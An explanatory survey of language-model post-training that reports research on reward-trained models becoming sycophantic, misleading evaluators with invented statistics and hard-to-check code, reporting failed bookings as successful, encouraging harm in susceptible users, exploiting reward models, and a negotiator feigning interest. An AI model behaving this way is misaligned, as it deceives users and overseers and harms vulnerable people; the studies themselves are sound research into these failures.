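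Part of the dispute depends on what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it solves the problem about 60 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks training only selects among existing abilities can say that nothing was added, because the base model could already do every step, but the user now has a system that can solve a problem it almost never solved before.

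Selection among behaviors the model already has is the better explanation for an assistant's tone, format and readiness to refuse. A few examples in the prompt can produce these traits without training, and they account for most of the tokens that training changes. Selection is a less convincing explanation for long reasoning, where imitation can add methods from outside the model and RL can make it regularly solve problems it rarely solved before.

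### Training a character

If a base model can continue text in many voices, developers can choose which one the assistant uses. Anthropic's 2024 post on Claude's character describes how the company did this for Claude 3, using a variant of its constitutional method. Researchers listed traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model wrote user messages that would bring out a trait, wrote several replies to each with the traits in view, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the traits. The company trained a preference model, another name for a reward model, on these rankings. No human ranked the replies, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

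Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and Hubinger published an open version of the procedure in *Open Character Training* (2025). They gave three open models 11 characters, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones. They combined preference training with imitation of text in which the model reflected on its own character. The trained characters withstood users' attempts to break them better than characters set by a prompt, and the models' scores on standard ability tests hardly changed.

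That result fits the selection view, since a model could change its whole manner without becoming much more or less capable. It also means that ability tests are a poor way to detect a change in character. The procedure worked for a malevolent character as well as a caring one, so the assistant's character depended on the description the developers wrote.

### Recipes in use

Published recipes now combine imitation, learned judgements and checkable rewards. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 and the Allen Institute for AI's 2025 report on Olmo 3 are detailed enough to compare with InstructGPT.

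| | InstructGPT | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Demonstrations written by people for about 13,000 prompts | Thousands of worked solutions, and later about 800,000 examples, mostly from an earlier stage of the model | About 20 billion tokens, mostly worked reasoning written by models |
| Learned judgements | A reward model trained on people's rankings | Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness | DPO on pairs of model-written replies, then a language model as judge of general chat |
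| Checkable rewards | None | Mathematics, code and logic | Mathematics, code and precise instructions |

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with checkable rewards and no demonstrations. It reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. Chu and colleagues, whose own runs failed, attribute the difference in results to the base model, since theirs did not follow instructions well enough to earn any reward. For R1, DeepSeek added demonstrations before and after the main RL stage, partly to make the answers readable.

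In the final RL stage, DeepSeek used its preference-based reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led the policy to exploit their errors. These models shape the assistant's manner with people. DeepSeek used the checkable rewards, which were more reliable, throughout the stage.

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute built DPO pairs by taking the preferred reply from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, so nobody had to judge each pair. The RLHF Book reports that the RL stage for the later Olmo 3.1 Think took four weeks on 200 GPUs. That is about 134,000 GPU hours, close to the 147,000 that DeepSeek used for R1. Motif 3, from 2026, adds the on-policy distillation described earlier.

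Companies that keep their models closed name their training methods but rarely give figures. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits. When the company published its new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible replies, so the same text is used for both imitation and reward. According to OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Neither card gives the number of demonstrations or comparisons, or the weight of each reward. If a closed assistant becomes warmer or more evasive after an update, outsiders can't tell whether new demonstrations, a new reward model or a rewritten description of its character caused the change.

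## Flattery and misleading answers as effects of approval rewards

Sycophancy means fitting a reply to what the user believes or wants to hear at the cost of accuracy. Agreement alone is not sycophantic, since users are often right. Approval looks the same in the training data whether a rater liked a reply because it was correct or because it was pleasant. A system trained to win approval can therefore learn to give correct replies or pleasant ones, and pleasant ones are sometimes easier to produce.

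### Agreement in assistants and in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2. They asked each one to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and varied only what the user said about the text. The assistants were more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

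The assistants also deferred to users on matters of fact. When the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. All five assistants could name who wrote 15 famous poems, but when a user credited a poem to the wrong poet, they often analysed it as that poet's work without correcting the error.

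To see whether human judgements encourage this, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It was right 71.3 per cent of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but a reply can't both be truthful and match the user's beliefs when the user is mistaken.

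*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates deserved agreement from flattery. The study used a language model to rate how much each reply agreed with the user, from 0 to 6, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The model matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test items. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed with the user more than its rival did, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

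| | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between replies from two models, and Community Alignment collects judgements from annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was right, although Arena voters favoured it most in the last row, where it was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like flattery. They add that when a dataset contains many valid claims, people can have good reasons to prefer agreement, and a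 model trained on their choices can still learn that agreement earns reward.

### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores slightly higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens, starting from the formula for the optimal policy. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply endorses the user's mistaken belief and 0 if it does not. Reward training changes the probability of agreement by:

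$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1)-P_{\rho}(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\rho\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing replies tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$ than other replies, with each reply weighted by its probability under the reference model ρ. Agreement increases exactly when this covariance is positive. Under weak optimisation, when 1/β is small, the change is approximately:

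$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\rho(A,r)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$$

Here $p$ is the reference model's probability of agreeing, $\bar r_1$ is the average score of the agreeing replies, and $\bar r_0$ is the average score of the other replies.

Suppose the user with the weak business plan believes it is good, so that only the flattering reply B agrees with the user. The reference model writes B 30 per cent of the time, B scores 2, and the average score of all replies is 1.1. The covariance between agreement and score is 0.3 × (2 − 1.1) = 0.27, so B's probability initially rises at a rate of 0.27 per unit of 1/β. At 1/β = 0.1, it has risen from 30 to about 32.7 per cent. At 1/β = 1, the linear estimate is 57 per cent, close to the exact value of 59 per cent.

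The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the outcome depend on the earlier imitation stage. This factor is 0.21 in this example but would be 0.01 if the reference model flattered one user in 100.

Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential gives heavy weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, one in 100 agreeing replies scores 6, and the rest score 0. Agreement has the lower average score, and at β = 2 it becomes less common. At β = 1, where optimisation is stronger, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is 5.0 for agreeing replies and 2.7 for corrections, so agreement becomes more common.

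This amplification could be large. Leaving out ties, the reply that agreed more won in Anthropic's comparison data by odds of 35.5 to 24.9, or 1.43 to 1, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.35 in the Bradley–Terry model. If two replies differed only by this amount, the optimum would multiply the odds of the more agreeable one by 1.43 at β = 1 and by about 1,200 at β = 0.05. Real training seldom gets that far, and real replies differ in many other ways.

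Shapira and colleagues also trace the score difference back to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections when the average log odds of raters preferring the agreeing reply are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is reckless. They choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward is higher on average for corrections.

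They then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they sampled 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher as n grew and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

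The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing replies and its other replies. For the business plan at β = 1, they are 7.39 and 2.23, so the penalty is 1.20 and B's score falls from 2 to 0.80. The new optimum produces A 61 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 9 per cent. Flattery stays at its original level, while the rest of the reward still moves probability from the evasive reply to the frank one. This policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum among all policies that flatter no more than the reference model does.

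The penalty prevents flattery from increasing but does not remove existing flattery. It also requires a detector that can recognise both a false belief and an endorsement of it. A policy trained against this detector may learn to agree in ways it misses, for example by leaving out a relevant objection. The researchers proved that the penalty is the smallest one that prevents this increase, but they did not train a model with it.

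They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the replies, because someone with a misconception will favour the reply that repeats it. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers judged replies to their own prompts, but InstructGPT's contractors mostly did not. The conjecture is untested, but it would apply to any chatbot trained on its users' clicks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

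On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the instructions in ChatGPT's system message, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

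The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, recent data and memory (information kept from a user's earlier chats). One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

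The company did not publish the weights it used, but a hypothetical example shows how a signal with less weight can still change which reply scores higher. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 2 points and a flattering one 1, while the click signal gives them 0 and 3. With weights of 0.9 for the primary signal and 0.1 for the click signal, the frank reply scores higher, 1.8 to 1.2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.6 to 1.4.

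Before the release, evaluations on stored prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company went ahead because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to obtain.

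Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B test results look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. The company planned an optional early test phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle updates. In its first post, OpenAI had said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

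These posts are OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company did not publish results for versions trained with and without the click signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. The incident still shows that a model can pass a developer's tests and please trial users while becoming worse in a way the developer recognises within days.

### Wrong answers that persuade evaluators

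A system can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to see. Sharma and colleagues compared persuasive replies that endorsed 266 common misconceptions with replies that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher in 45 per cent of cases. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Another reward model had selected each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts, so the endorsements were more persuasive than a typical sycophantic reply.

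Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary reward training produces such replies without anyone asking for them. In their first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers first trained the model by imitation, then applied PPO with a reward model trained either on people's evaluations of arguments on this task or on Chatbot Arena votes.

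The second task was programming. No reward model was available, so the researchers studied how people check code and found that people write two or three simple tests. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests supplied with the problem, out of an average of 34. This reward correlated with human judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgements.

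Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had written them before or after reward training. The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten programming students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

| | Reading, reward from task ratings | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
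|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers approved (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken judgements, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Reward training hardly improved the answers' correctness, so the rise in approval was mostly undeserved. In the first column, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than random guessing. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after reward training.

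Before reward training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and when the model invented evidence, evaluators found it more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one case, the program written before training failed the evaluator's first test, even though it passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 26.8 per cent for the program written after training.

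The evaluators were still careful. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on the new programs than on the old ones (558 seconds compared with 540). In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of imitated human judgement. The answers became more accurate and the wrong ones misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward.

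The models were small, and evaluators with more time or expertise might have caught more errors. But the evaluators had better conditions for judging answers than people who rate replies while using a chatbot, and one experiment used Chatbot Arena votes, a widely accepted source of feedback.

### Targeting susceptible users

A model usually has no information about a paid rater, but a user's messages can show what that user will reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on simulated user feedback. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the assistant on the best- and worst-rated conversations, using a method that learns from individual replies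 marked good or bad, then repeated the process with new conversations.

They built four kinds of situation. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In the second, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the error. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky. In the fourth, they raised political questions in a way that revealed their opinions.

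Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to encourage users' harmful wishes, report failed bookings as successful and omit the dangers of risky choices. It also agreed with extreme political views, though it was already fairly sycophantic on politics at the start. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same increase in harmful behaviour.

In these runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible and included hints about the users' character in the text the model received. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

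Such a small group can have this effect because the model can reply differently to different prompts. Suppose encouragement gets a reward of 1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. If the model could not tell these users apart, encouragement would average −0.96 and the model would learn to avoid it. If it can, it gets the most reward by encouraging only the susceptible 2 per cent, and the other users' disapproval does not lower the reward for those replies.

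Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training examples. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead learned a less obvious way to avoid bad ratings, which was to discourage users from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination.

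Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same after training, despite the change in behaviour. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without fixing the behaviour. To detect the change, a developer would have had to examine conversations like those used in training, including some with susceptible users.

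The experiment shows what behavior this kind of training can produce, but not how often that behavior occurs in commercial products. No real people took part, and the researchers call their risky-advice setup unrealistic because users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

### Flattery in advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 chatbots endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the chatbots did so about 48 per cent more often than people, whose rate was 39 per cent. The article doesn't make clear whether the 48 per cent is a relative difference, which would put the chatbots' rate at about 58 per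 cent, or a gap in percentage points, which would put it at about 87 per cent.

The researchers also tested the chatbots on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, yet the chatbots sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The chatbots also endorsed the act in 47 per cent of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

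Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people's judgement. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read either a reply that took their side or one that did not. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The flattering version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

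People who received the flattering replies felt more in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined conflicts and 25 per cent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent respectively. Making the reply warm and human-like instead of neutral did not significantly change these effects, and neither did telling participants that a person had written it. The effects were larger among participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

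The study compared flattery with disagreement, so part of the gap may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault. The study also recorded what people intended to do, and some who felt unwilling to apologise may have done so a day later. Even so, the third experiment is stronger evidence about ordinary use than a test with invented users or imagined conflicts, and its effects were smaller.

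Participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained on ratings or return visits would therefore reward the version that made people less willing to make amends. OpenAI's plan to favour long-term satisfaction could also reward flattery if the company measured satisfaction by whether users come back.

### Causes other than RLHF

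RLHF is probably not the only cause of sycophancy, although some of this evidence suggests that it contributes. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. A base model trained on conversations mostly between people who share views would predict agreement, and demonstrations written to sound supportive could strengthen that tendency.

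Reward training had mixed effects. As Claude 2's training continued, its feedback became more biased towards what users liked, and it repeated their mistakes about poems more often. But when the same reward model picked the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated such mistakes and accepted wrong suggestions less often. InstructGPT's truthfulness on common misconceptions also nearly doubled during reward training. If Claude 2's reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, training should have removed it, but it did not.

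AI judges can introduce the same bias without any human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic replies. They wrote one set of grading rules that emphasised each value and another that played it down, then used them to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher in the models trained on the rules that emphasised a value. They had picked the values to produce this effect, and values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

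Information supplied during use had a larger effect. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when that conversation came from a different person, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. No model's weights changed, so memory and personalisation can make an assistant more sycophantic without further training. Because the messages were deliberately difficult, the result does not measure how often this happens in everyday chats.

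### Reducing sycophancy

Developers can try to reduce sycophancy by changing the imitation data, the comparisons or the reward. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues that fine-tuned models on synthetic examples for this purpose. Such examples can pair the same question with opposite user opinions and give the same correct answer each time, so that the user's opinion no longer helps to predict the reply.

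For comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting a more representative group of annotators and checking the data separately for valid and invalid claims. Developers can then give more weight to examples in which the user needs correcting. Removing all agreeable replies would teach a model to contradict even users who are right.

Sharma and colleagues got the Claude 2 reward model to consistently select less sycophantic replies, without new data, by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. A better judge could reduce sycophancy much further. When a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the added exchange chose a sycophantic reply about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal judge that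 always preferred the truth.

Penalties also work in practice, at least when software selects among finished replies (best-of-n). Shapira and colleagues report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy in this setting by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has yet tested whether a penalty can do this throughout reward training without losing the helpfulness that the training is meant to add.

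## Conversation systems trained to bargain, hold attention and sell

Flattery is a side effect of training on approval, but developers can also deliberately train a system to bargain, hold attention or sell. They can keep most of the procedure and change the label that the reward model learns to predict, for example from a rater's preference to whether the user makes a booking.

### Changing the label

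*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model to write advertisements using click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, in place of people's choices between two texts. The rest of the method follows InstructGPT, with a Bradley–Terry reward model and then PPO. The reward model identified the better-performing text only about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers also added a length penalty because the model tended to write longer text.

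A different label can change the ranking of the same replies. Suppose 40 per cent of users with a weak business plan write again after the frank reply A, 55 per cent after the flattering reply B, and 70 per cent after the evasive reply C, because they still have no answer. Raters put B first, but a reward model trained on whether the user writes again would put C first. Best-of-4 sampling with that model would raise the share of users who get the evasive reply from 20 to 59 per cent.

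The new label has to be something software can record, such as a click, a payment or a survey answer. Training also needs many conversations, because outcomes such as sales are rare and depend on much besides the wording. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a rise in sales from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent of conversations takes about 80,000 conversations with each version, while detecting a rise in approval from 50 to 60 per cent takes about 400. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) deals with one outside influence, the product itself, by comparing each generated advertisement with a human-written one for the same item.

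An advertisement is a single message, but a sale may follow 20 turns of conversation. The developer then has to decide how much credit for the sale to give each turn.

### Negotiators rewarded for points

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks at Facebook to bargain over books, hats and balls. Two players see the same five to seven items, but each has private values for them that add up to 10 points. They negotiate in ordinary English, and both score 0 if they fail to agree.

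The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 dialogues between crowdworkers. It wrote fluently but compromised too readily. When it negotiated with itself, 76 per cent of its messages matched messages in the training data word for word.

A copy of this model then practised against the original in 4,086 simulated conversations. After each one, the software gave every token that the learner had written a reward based on the final result:

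$$R_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}(r-\mu)$$

Here $r$ is the learner's points, $\mu$ is its running average, $T$ is the length of the dialogue and $\gamma$ is 0.95. If a deal earns 8 points and the average is 6, the last token gets a reward of 2, and a token 20 tokens earlier gets 0.72. A clumsy opening therefore gets some reward whenever the deal turns out well, and such errors average out only over many conversations.

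The researchers also tried planning with "rollouts". Before each turn, the system wrote ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation could end after each one, and sent the message with the highest average result. This is best-of-n with simulated outcomes in place of a reward model's scores.

The table shows results against people, who believed that they were negotiating with another person.

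| | Points per agreed deal | Partner's points per agreed deal | Talks that reached a deal | Points across all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 6.2 | 7.6 | 76.5% | 4.7 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 6.4 | 7.5 | 67.3% | 4.3 |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.1 | 7.4 | 72.1% | 5.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.0 | 7.1 | 57.2% | 4.6 |

The last version was the only one to outscore its human partners, but it reached so few deals with them that it scored slightly lower overall than plain imitation. Reinforcement learning without rollouts scored lower still. Against the simulated partner, which was the imitation model, the last version reached a deal 94.4 per cent of the time and averaged 8.3 points. It had learned to repeat the same demand, which worked on that model, but people often preferred no points to giving in. Training had exploited a weakness in an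 imperfect stand-in for people, much as a policy exploits a flawed reward model.

Reward training also pulled the negotiators' messages away from human language. The researchers saw this when they updated both negotiators, so they kept one fixed and added an imitation update after every four reinforcement updates. The learner's perplexity on human messages still rose from 5.47 to 5.86, though some of that rise may reflect a different bargaining strategy instead of worse English. The system with rollouts also annoyed human partners by opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer.

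Lewis and colleagues also found the system feigning interest in items it didn't need. In one dialogue, the two hats were worth all 10 of its points and the four books were worth nothing. It asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the books as if making a concession and took both hats. The researchers conclude that their models learned to deceive without anyone designing them to, since the reward counted only points. They report many cases but no rate, and people also commonly ask for more than they want when bargaining, so it is unclear how much more often the trained system did this than the people it had imitated.

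### Messages that follow a plan

Meta's Cicero handled the problem of credit by separating the choice of a goal from the writing of messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022) built it for a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Players need allies to do well, but their promises aren't binding.

The dialogue model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned by imitation from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 online games. For every message, another model inferred the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. The dialogue model learned to write the message given these moves, which the researchers call the message's intent. During play, a planning program supplied the intent. For example, a plan to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's help could produce a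 message asking that neighbour for support.

The planner predicts each player's moves by weighing their expected value against how far they depart from human play. At each step it uses the formula for the optimal policy in reward training, with human play as the reference model and success in the game as the reward.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to estimate the value of positions, but not to train the system to write messages. They therefore did not have to work out how much each message contributed to the final result.

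Separate filters then screened the candidate messages for nonsense, for contradictions with the plan, and for anything that would hurt Cicero's position, such as warning a player of an attack.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than once. The researchers did not tell opponents during the games that one player was an AI. Cicero sent some messages that contradicted its plans, and it modelled the effect of a message only on the current turn, not on its longer relationship with another player.

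Cicero's wins don't show that its messages were persuasive. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), Cicero won 20 of 24 games against people. Before each round of negotiation, players entered the moves they planned to make. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move they had not planned. Cicero persuaded people in 10.9 per cent of its attempts, while people persuaded each other in 21.1 per cent of theirs.

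In another 180 games, copies of Cicero played one another with different amounts of communication. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) compared with sending random messages. Playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8.

Cicero also broke fewer commitments to people than people broke to it, yet players marked 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. These players knew that an AI was playing and often identified it, so suspicion may have reduced its success. The software that detected persuasion also made errors. Despite these limits, Cicero is much better evidence for planning than for persuasive language. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) draws a similar conclusion and suggests that specialised training in communication may matter less than researchers had thought.

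### Rewarding longer chats and return visits

The operator of a social chatbot can see whether people keep using it, and can train on that instead of a score. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on this kind of data at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters.

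They started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature. Ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. They then labelled replies in three ways, using a dataset of 50 million partial conversations:

- A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages. With K = 2, the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation get a label of 1 and the last two get 0.
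- A reply counted as good if the user did not press the button that asks for another version.
- A reply counted as good if the user gave it enough stars out of four.

The first rule is a crude way to assign credit to single turns, because it counts two good replies as bad examples when a user leaves satisfied or has to catch a train.

The reward models were versions of GPT-2. For each reply, a reward model scored four candidates and the app sent the one with the highest score. The table compares the chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot using none, over 30 days. Retention is the share of new users who used the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

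| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10 per cent of users had returned without a reward model, about 13 per cent would return with the third one. The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so prolonging a conversation and bringing the user back next month are different targets. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

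Star ratings worked less well. About 84 per cent of rated replies had received the full four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. Training a reward model on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, compared with 5 points for giving it ten times as many parameters.

The study is a company preprint with unfinished passages, including results given as "X%". The researchers claim in the abstract that conversations became up to 70 per cent longer, but the largest gain over the baseline in their reported tests is 54 per cent, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. They treat longer use as evidence that people enjoy the app, but did not measure whether users felt better or worse, or whether some wanted to stop.

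Meta has since described a similar process on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which the company refined over 15 generations starting from Llama 3.1. Meta used reward models to estimate engagement, and trained the chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight newly deployed models increased engagement in seven-day tests, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The chatbots also went from following 59.2 per cent of instructions to 84.8 per cent over the project, so people may have used them more partly because they worked better.

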